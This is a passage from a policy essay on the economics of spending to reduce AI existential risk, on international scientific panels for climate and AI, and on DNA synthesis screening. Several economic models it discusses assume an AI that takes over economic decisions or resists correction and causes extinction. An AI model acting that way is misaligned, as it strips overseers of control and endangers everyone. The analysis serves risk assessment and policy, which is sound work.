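If α is less than *k* + 2, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total. Otherwise they never shrink, and the total has no limit. With α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, each disaster adds a tenth as much as the one before. With α = 3.5 and *k* = 1, it adds about three times as much, so worse disasters always matter more. A fat tail makes the total unlimited only if people are also sufficiently averse to risk.

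Weitzman's main contribution was a reason to expect a very fat tail. If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve and analysts know its width, the probability of extreme losses falls quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite. But analysts have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be much wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths fattens the tail enough to make the expected loss infinite. More data makes the wide curves less likely, but no finite amount rules them out. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

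An infinite loss would justify any expense, so he capped it. The cap, λ, resembles the value of a statistical life, but it stands for civilisation as a whole and is measured per person, in multiples of current consumption. When α is 2, his equations imply that people would give up a share *w* of their consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability *q*, where

*w* / (1 − *w*) = *q* × λ.

Weitzman's example has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and a λ of 1,000. The product is 5, so people would give up 83% of their consumption. With a λ of 100, roughly what studies find for an ordinary human life, they would give up 33%. The cap keeps the answer finite, but the answer now depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

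### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus thought the theorem applied in fewer cases than Weitzman suggested. He pointed out that, with an uncapped utility function, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. This is a good argument against assuming infinite losses, but Weitzman had already capped losses in his analysis, and the objection doesn't help in choosing the cap.

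Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in the evidence. He argued that records of the ancient climate put a fairly high but secure upper bound on climate sensitivity, and that past collapses in consumption don't have a tail fat enough to trigger the theorem. The second argument is weaker, because countries that suffered wars and depressions usually had an outside world to trade with while they recovered, and there would be no outside world after a global catastrophe.

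Nordhaus's best point is that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies, and a government needs to know how much a given measure would improve that future. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their destructiveness would be no reason to spend money trying to stop them. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case where the extreme tail must decide policy, though he advised economists to keep looking for one.

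Weitzman named other catastrophes that might deserve the same treatment, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change more worrying than any of them, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition. He compared the risks by how much people already know about them. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from orbits and past collisions, but people have never before added this much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere this quickly. By that standard, advanced AI belongs with climate change, since it has no record of past cases and no obvious physical limit on the damage it could do.

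### From COVID-19 to AI

The capped utility function came from health economics. Robert Hall and Charles Jones had used essentially the same one in 2007 to study health spending. In 2020 they and Peter Klenow applied this kind of reasoning to COVID-19 and estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths, assuming the disease would kill 0.44% of people. Actual mortality was about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity.

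Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, carried the method over to AI. He imagines a person who spends an amount *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. The probability of extinction, *r*, falls as *x* rises, and *V* is the discounted benefit of the life that follows if humanity survives. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much as it gains:

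*u*′(*c*) = −*r*′(*x*) × *V*.

The left side is the enjoyment lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, times the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives

*x*/*c* = [−*r*′(*x*) × *x*/*r*] × *r* × [*V* / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))].

If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*). The first bracket is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last is the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. So the condition is

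*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

This formula is close to Weitzman's, except that Jones has added a first factor for the effect of policy. Nordhaus had found that effect missing from Weitzman's dismal theorem.

For a rough answer, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth $10 million. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption, and

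0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He concludes that it could be optimal to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

In Jones's full model, the effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The coefficient of risk aversion is 2, and future generations get no weight. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.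 With the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%.

In the published chapter, Jones (2025) still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

The percentages from the full model conflict with its own inputs, however. In the baseline, Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit worth only 30% of a year's GDP. Yet in the model people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, more than one and a half years' GDP in total. This appears to be because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but compares the benefit with a single year of lost consumption. The mismatch wouldn't matter for a one-off payment to avoid a pandemic, but it matters a lot for a ten-year programme.

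Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect in Jones's equations as making the risk ten times smaller. The best spending is then 15.8% for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, it is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year if spread over a decade.

This correction weakens the argument but does not refute it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Jones's percentages still hold for anyone who accepts those estimates, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% needs another reason to spend, such as concern for people not yet born. Jones considers a case in which one future generation, as large as the present one, also counts. With all ten years of cost included, that case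 justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year on a 1% risk.

### What growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had earlier asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. He says the risk figures are made up for illustration. People should keep using AI as long as a year of growth is worth more to them than the risk it brings. They should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

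The time the multiple takes to reach 10 depends on α. When α is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so the value of life rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries about a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When α is 2, people who already live comfortably gain much less from getting richer. The multiple reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. When α is 3, the accepted risk is 2%. In a variant where the danger comes all at once, the highest accepted risk is 2% or less when α is 2 or 3.

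The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below the current value of life, so people should stop at once whatever their α. But Jones finds that if AI cures diseases and extends lives, people can reasonably accept a much larger risk, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about a social planner like the one in DICE. They assume that AI takes over the main economic decisions. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, or begin with good ones and later resist correction. The table compares the extinction risk the planner would accept with Jones's results. Growiec and Prettner's figures assume immediate extinction, 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate.

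| Risk aversion (α) | Accepted risk, Jones | Accepted risk, Growiec and Prettner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | Not given |

In both models, the accepted risk falls steeply as α rises, but at α = 2 they differ by a factor of several thousand. Most of the gap comes from how they value life. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption whatever α is, to match American estimates. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With their utility function, a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption when α is 1, about 430 when α is 1.5 and about 47,000 when α is 2. The first value is plausible, but hardly anyone would give up 430 years' consumption to live one more year. Their conclusion that the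 planner should almost never accept the risk when α is above 1 therefore depends heavily on how they scale consumption.

Their best-known spending result uses α = 1, so it avoids this problem. It assumes a 1% chance that the AI is harmful from the start, and a 1% chance that an initially good AI resists correction and causes extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up about 25%.

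Growiec and Prettner present these as very low risks, in line with the views of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%. But their planner chooses after AI has taken over, when the two risks total about 2%. In their illustration of LeCun's view, the overall chance is 200 times smaller, mainly because AI is very unlikely to take over. Someone who shares that view would pay much less today.

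The calculation also assumes that the planner's money buys complete safety. The 10% is the most that such a guarantee would be worth, and the calculation doesn't include how much safety the money would buy. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current investment in safety is colossally inadequate. They may be right, but placing a high value on safety doesn't show that more research can provide it.

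### Opinions as probabilities

Each of these calculations needs a probability of catastrophe, and for AI that probability comes from opinion. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01% to above 95%. Growiec and Prettner chose the detailed probabilities that make up those totals themselves, because nobody had asked the experts for them.

Capping the loss makes this disagreement harder to set aside. Once extinction has a fixed value, the expected loss depends only on the average probability. Suppose a government gives 99% of the weight to an estimate of 0.01% and 1% of the weight to an estimate of 95%. The average is

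0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 95% ≈ 0.96%,

almost exactly Jones's baseline. Nearly all of it comes from the one pessimist. Weitzman's tail has come back as a question about how seriously to take the most worried expert, and economics has no method for answering that.

Jones's simulations don't settle the matter either. He draws a risk at random, finds the best spending for that risk, and averages the results. A government has to choose a single budget before it knows the true risk, and the best choice may differ from that average.

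Some economists question whether an AI with harmful goals would cause a catastrophe. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a very powerful AI with no concern for people might trade with them or tax them instead of destroying them, because it would want what they produce. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, have nowhere to flee and have nothing to offer an AI that cares only about the present. The argument is useful because neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner model an AI's incentives. But it assumes that people produce something the AI can't make more cheaply for itself, which would not be true in the fully automated economy that Growiec and Prettner describe.

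### What a dollar of safety buys

Barrage and Nordhaus can estimate what it costs to cut emissions because engineers know the prices of wind turbines, heat pumps and nuclear plants. AI safety has no equivalent cost curve. In his simulations, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from none to 99% of the avoidable risk, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little is known.

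The shape of the curve matters as well as its level. Jones's rough calculation assumes that each 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by the same small percentage, however little people spend now, so doubling a tiny budget reduces risk cheaply. His full model assumes that the first dollar achieves only slightly more than the next, so a small programme offers no cheap gains. With ten years of cost counted, the rough method therefore still supports spending 0.18% of GDP on a 1% risk while the full model supports spending nothing, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

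The more modest case for funding some research to reduce AI risk holds across a much wider range of inputs. Take a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of Jones's baseline, and value each life at $5 million, half the usual figure. Removing the risk completely would be worth $5,000 to each American, or about $1.7 trillion in total. A programme that removed one-thousandth of the risk would be worth $1.7 billion, or about $170 million at LeCun's estimate of 0.01%. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has certainly risen since then, but the comparison suggests that a government doesn't have to be alarmed about AI to fund research with a small chance of success. It does have to believe that the research can remove a thousandth of the risk, which may or may not be true. The same calculation can't justify spending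 a particular share of GDP, because reasonable changes to the probability or the effectiveness move that share from zero to more than 15%.

### Who pays and who decides

Jones uses one representative person, and Growiec and Prettner use one planner, so whoever pays for safety also receives the benefit, as in GATE. This roughly describes a government that restricts its own economy during a pandemic, but not an AI company, which bears the full cost of delaying a model while almost everyone the delay protects is outside the company.

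Some people also have reason to accept more risk than others. In Jones's growth model, somebody with an α of 1 would accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction that somebody with an α of 2 would find unacceptable. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they would accept more risk than richer people. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and think such people are unusually tolerant of existential risk. If so, a calculation based on the average citizen shows what would be good for that citizen but poorly predicts what will happen.

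Jones recognises that AI companies cause large harms to others and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. The obvious precedent is a carbon tax, which also makes companies pay for the harm they cause. But a carbon tax rewards any company that cuts its emissions. A chip tax would raise money and slow all developers somewhat, but it would charge careful and reckless developers the same amount for the same chips.

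## International scientific panels

Governments currently get their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe from whichever experts they choose to believe, and those estimates can decide an entire safety budget. Governments had a similar problem with climate change in the 1980s, and they created the IPCC so that they could all start from the same account of the science. People who want an IPCC for AI usually want its authority, which comes partly from a slow procedure in which governments take part at almost every stage.

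### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's 195 member governments meet about twice a year. At the start of each assessment they elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work, and they later agree on an outline, a timetable and a budget. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, another covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and a third covers ways to cut emissions. The central secretariat has only 15 staff, according to Hughes and colleagues, because volunteer authors write the reports with help from small support units.

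Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau chooses among the nominees, looking for a mix of regions, disciplines and experience. For the Sixth Assessment, which ended in 2023, it chose 743 authors and editors from about 2,827 nominations, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet.

IPCC authors write a first draft from published research, and any interested expert can comment on it. They then revise the draft and add a Summary for Policymakers, and experts and governments comment on both. Governments comment again on the final version of the summary. The authors must answer in writing every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. The Sixth Assessment received 206,478 comments, or nearly 280 for each author and editor, according to another IPCC (2024) factsheet.

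Finally, government delegates meet the authors, usually for a week, and approve the summary line by line. They accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, which, according to the IPCC (2024), means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced.

Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva, who observed IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, describes in *Governmental Approval* how authors sit on a podium while delegates propose changes to each sentence. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a huddle at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a formal group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The delegates may find new wording, record their disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

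IPCC authors also have some power, because the panel would face severe criticism if governments changed a finding without the authors' consent. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

### What approval buys

A government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report. Diplomats generally expect nobody to reopen an approved finding at the UN climate talks. Campaigners have also begun to use the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

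Approving a report's text doesn't commit a government to act on it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, then had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

It is hard to tell how much government approval of a panel's findings adds, because nobody can rerun climate politics without it. The nearest comparison is ozone. Scientific and technical panels advise the members of the Montreal Protocol, and governments don't negotiate their findings line by line. Yet Rhodes and Kemp judge the ozone treaties effective and the climate treaties mostly ineffective. Ozone was an easier problem, since a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could sell substitutes,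 but it shows that governments sometimes act on scientific findings they haven't negotiated.

### What approval costs

Governments can remove politically awkward findings during approval. At the 2014 session on cutting emissions, delegates argued over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. As time ran short without agreement, delegates removed disputed material, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*. De Pryck adds that authors sometimes censor themselves beforehand because they know which statements governments will reject.

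The damage is limited, because deleted material usually stays in the full report and many government comments simply make the summary clearer. But ministers are far more likely to read the summary than the full chapters.

The other cost is time. The table uses dates from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute over the current assessment.

| Assessment | Start | Time taken to agree a timetable | Final report | Total time |
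| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | November 1988 | 7 months | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | 1 year 4 months | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | 1 year 1 month | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 1 year 8 months | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 1 year 5 months | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
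| Sixth | October 2015 | 1 year 11 months | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | No agreement after 3 years 5 months | Due in 2029 | About 6 years |

The pandemic and an unusual number of special reports delayed the IPCC's sixth assessment, but assessments had begun taking longer well before then. The first took less than two years and gave diplomats a basis for negotiating the 1992 UN climate convention. An intergovernmental panel can therefore work quickly, at least while it is new and the literature is small. It seems to slow down as the science grows and governments learn how much the wording matters.

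The current delay is mostly political. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends in late 2028. Dozens of countries want all three working group reports by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in calling for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. They argue that poorer countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that some countries are clearly obstructing the work, but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate.

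In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and, for the sixth meeting in a row, failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's three reports. They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained, two of which would deliver all three reports in 2028.

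The governments met again online in December and agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026. Requiring consensus gives each government a stake in the findings, but it also lets a handful of governments delay the rest. At an earlier meeting, Skea complained that the IPCC was "deliberating on pronouns and footnotes" while a category 5 hurricane crossed the Caribbean, as Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports.

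### Panels for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing scientific body, although new techniques keep changing what a weapons programme could do. The chemical weapons treaty has had an advisory board of independent experts since the 1990s. In 2022 the biological convention's members agreed to develop a way of reviewing relevant science and set up a working group to design it. The group had to decide whether the reviewers should be a committee open to every state, a small team of selected experts, or a combination. It works by consensus, and its members had not reached agreement by the end of 2024. The convention's three-person support unit would also have struggled to run such a body without more money.

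Plans for an international panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, have moved faster. Resistance already kills more than a million people a year, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly called for an independent panel to gather evidence on it. Hughes and colleagues studied the IPCC to help design the panel and presented their findings at a workshop in Lagos in April 2025.

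Their main advice is that the people who must act on a panel's findings should help produce them. At the IPCC those people are governments, which approve the findings and help choose the questions. The IPCC also pays for delegates and experts from poorer countries to travel to its meetings, although that doesn't give them equal access to journals or research money.

Hughes and colleagues also point out that the choice of parent organisation affects which ministries take part. This matters a great deal for drug resistance because antibiotics are given to farm animals as well as to people. A panel attached only to the World Health Organization might hear mostly from health ministries and lack influence over farming.

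The advice is based on long study of the IPCC and on talks with people who have worked in it or researched it, 14 of the 28 invited. They know in detail how the IPCC works, but people who have given years to an institution may overestimate how much its procedures achieve. The study also doesn't test whether a panel without government approval would have done as well.

Applied to AI, the advice implies, perhaps unintentionally, that developers should help to write the assessment, because they hold much of the evidence and would have to carry out many of the safety measures. They also have the most to lose from an unfavourable one. The ozone treaty's technical panels have managed a milder version of this conflict for decades by including industry engineers, who knew which substitutes would work.

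### Two assessments of AI

AI has two international assessments, and governments do not control the text of either. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries and the EU backed it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it, and more than 30 people write it.

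More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on the drafts. The printed list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The advisers give technical feedback only, and the writers decide whether to follow it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also supplied reviewers. The advisers can disagree in public. Pouget and colleagues recount that Ireland's adviser did so over the interim version, finding its tone "excessively negative".

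The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, each appointed for three years. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

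The General Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one. It called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

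Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. The American objection is more serious, because American companies develop many of the most capable models. Two of the 40 members are American, but they don't represent their government.

The panel first met in March 2026. It held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and released its preliminary report on 1 July. The full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

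| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 743 authors and editors in the last assessment | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors, agree the outline, approve the summary | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Pace | Five to seven years | About a year | Yearly, with briefs in between |
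| Scope | All aspects of climate change | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses |
| Evidence | Published research, mostly peer-reviewed | Published research, some not peer-reviewed | Existing research |

Neither AI body can make a company hand over data. The companies that review the *International AI Safety Report* can correct its mistakes, but they can also withhold what they know.

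The two reports share people and sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than a government might assume. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's preliminary report also cites it for some central points, including the evidence dilemma.

### Who should control the text

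In 2024, before the UN had settled on a design for its scientific panel on AI, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative convened experts to discuss the options. Pouget and colleagues drew on that meeting to argue that no single body could do all the work. Broad membership makes governments more likely to accept a report but delays it, and a strict preference for peer-reviewed research excludes the newest evidence.

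They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would spend several years broadly assessing AI's risks and benefits. Independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems. The UN would formally request the yearly report and use it as evidence, but either report could be published without waiting for the other.

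Choosing a host for the yearly report was difficult. The network of national AI safety institutes had expertise but too few member countries. The OECD had plenty of experience with technical reports but a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was more independent and inclusive but had weaker funding. In the end, the British-backed report simply continued.

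The UN departed from the other half of the plan. Its panel is led by scientists and reports every year, which is close to a design Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They warned that such a panel could dilute discussion of dangerous AI without securing the commitment that comes from involving governments. Both concerns have some basis. The preliminary report covers topics from farming to endangered languages, which leaves limited space for catastrophic risk, and no government has had to agree to any of the report.

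An IPCC-style panel on AI would probably have produced nothing yet. If it had first met in March 2026 and worked as quickly as the IPCC did on its first assessment, it would have finished around December 2027. It would also have needed the consent of the United States, which objects to the existing panel. Under the IPCC's rules, American delegates could have held up any sentence about American companies. If the United States had stayed away, the report would have had the other governments' endorsement but lacked that of the government whose support matters most for AI.

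In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how the panel's present design came about. The developing countries wanted more say in nominating the panel's experts and a limited channel for governments to guide its administration. Richer countries opposed any such channel because governments might use it to influence the findings. Both groups wanted to keep the panel independent of technology companies and of UN agencies, which compete with each other for money and mandates.

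The AI panel is independent, but it began without clear rules. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of governments that decides how to handle conflicts of interest, disagreements and drafts. The resolution that created the AI panel didn't specify who would decide these things or how. During the February vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on procedures among themselves and publish them.

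Rules on conflicts of interest matter particularly here because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A connection to a donor doesn't prove that anybody changed a finding, but without published rules, outsiders can't tell which members should have stepped aside from which discussions. Banning company researchers altogether would be a crude solution. The IPCC lets industry experts serve as authors under a formal conflict-of-interest policy.

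Other proposals would reduce the role of governments further. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers to run the panel without diplomats, while the paper on NeurIPS would have the research conference build consensus. A conference can call on thousands of reviewers who follow the field closely, which a panel of 40 cannot. However, many leading AI researchers work for the companies they would be assessing, and no government would have to respond to the conference's conclusions. A conference would be better suited to checking a panel's technical claims than to replacing the panel.

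### What the UN report leaves out

The preliminary report's largest omission is military AI. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses, so the report doesn't discuss autonomous weapons. The panel also considers the military aspects of malicious chemical and biological technology use to be outside its mandate. Governments probably wouldn't have created the panel without this limit, since few of them want UN scientists examining their weapons. But readers who treat the report as a survey of catastrophic risk will miss some of the most plausible routes to catastrophe, including an accident or a rapid escalation between armed states.

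Salvaggio makes a different complaint, that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people behind it. He argues that this undermines one of the report's own findings on information systems, which names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. He traces a gradual change in official definitions since 2019 that has obscured the people who build AI. A regulator who adopts the UN's wording could end up with rules that cover AI systems but not their makers.

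The criticism of the definition is fair, but it doesn't apply to the whole report. The panel also devotes a section to the power held by a few developers, and a lawyer who copies only the definition would leave out that context.

Some gaps in the panel's report reflect a lack of evidence. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from laws to company codes of ethics, but very little research on whether they work. It reports that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop and release engineered biological agents, but can't say how large the danger is or what would turn it into a deliberate pandemic. The report would give little help to a government choosing between two regulations, because someone first has to study what happens when governments introduce them.

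### What a panel assumes

The IPCC's method depends on a large scientific literature that anyone can read. Climate research nearly meets these conditions, although researchers in poorer countries have less access to journals and publish less in them. AI research is abundant, but much of the best work appears outside peer review, and a panel that used only peer-reviewed articles would be describing old models. The IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity accepts government reports and other unreviewed sources that it judges credible. An AI panel can do the same, but its members then have to check the work themselves.

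The method also depends on the facts changing slowly compared with the time it takes to write a report. For the Sixth Assessment, authors could cite research accepted by journals up to about one to three months before they finished the final draft. Such a report remains useful for years, because the physics doesn't change and global temperatures move by a fraction of a degree in a decade. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it doubles 10 to 18 times during a six-year assessment, and still two or three times between yearly reports.

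The UN panel's short briefs partly solve this problem. It could publish one on loss of control after the break-in at Hugging Face, without waiting for its next annual report. Oweke points out that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the reports. Less scrutiny seems acceptable for news of an incident, but it would be inadequate for a claim about what AI can never do. The *International AI Safety Report* has instead handled the problem by narrowing its subject. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous one had covered, to concentrate on risks from the newest capabilities.

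The hardest assumption for a scientific panel to satisfy is that no interested party is withholding important evidence. Climate scientists never needed Exxon's files, and a hospital can test bacteria for drug resistance without a drug company's permission. Biological weapons programmes are harder to assess because a state that breaks the Biological Weapons Convention will hide its laboratories, and a panel would mostly learn about new techniques rather than who was misusing them. Unreleased AI models are the hardest to assess because their developers control all access to them.

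Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies give confidential test results to trusted intermediaries, such as national AI safety institutes, which would combine and anonymise the results before passing them to scientists. This would help a panel describe the whole industry. It would be less useful when the risk comes from one model at one company, because anonymising the data might hide what a government needs to know. The intermediaries would also depend on companies to report honestly unless a law gave them the right to check.

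### The evidence dilemma

In the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, a government that acts early may establish an ineffective rule that is hard to remove, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

How long a government should wait depends partly on how fast a panel works, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new type of AI system is dangerous. A safeguard costs $10 billion and prevents all the harm, which would otherwise come to $100 billion. A scientific panel will eventually establish whether the danger is real. If it is, the chance that the harm arrives before the panel reports is *p*. A government that waits for the report and buys the safeguard only if necessary has an expected cost, in billions of dollars, of

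0.2 × [100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)] = 2 + 18*p*.

Acting at once costs $10 billion, so waiting is cheaper as long as *p* is below about 44%.

Suppose a real danger has a 15% chance of causing the harm in any given year. If the panel reports after one year, *p* is 15% and waiting costs $4.7 billion on average, less than half the price of acting at once, so the government should wait. If the panel reports after six years, *p* rises to 1 − 0.85^6, or about 62%, and waiting costs $13.2 billion on average, more than acting at once, so the government should act without waiting for the report.

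The example favors panels because it assumes the report settles the question. If a yearly report only repeats that "the evidence is uncertain", a year has passed and the government knows no more than it did before. Publishing more often reduces the dilemma only if the writers get new evidence, so for AI, access to companies' data may matter as much as how often the panel reports.

AI companies have already had to act without conclusive evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, the companies can loosen them, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen once it has spread. This is a good reason to demand less evidence for cheap, easily reversed precautions than for expensive or permanent ones.

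## Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders

*Synthesis screening* is a fairly cheap and reversible precaution against an engineered pandemic. Suppliers check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before filling the orders. Biologists once needed a physical sample of a virus to work on it. Now they can send a genetic sequence to a company that makes the DNA chemically and ships it. Vaccine developers rely on this service, but someone who wanted a dangerous pathogen and couldn't get a sample might try to use it too. Suppliers began screening voluntarily more than twenty years ago, and governments are now starting to require it.

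### From order to delivery

An order arrives as a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The supplier's software compares the string with databases of *sequences of concern*, genetic sequences that contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. In 2010 the US government recommended a "best match" method, in which the software finds the known sequence most similar to each stretch of the order and flags the stretch if that sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin.

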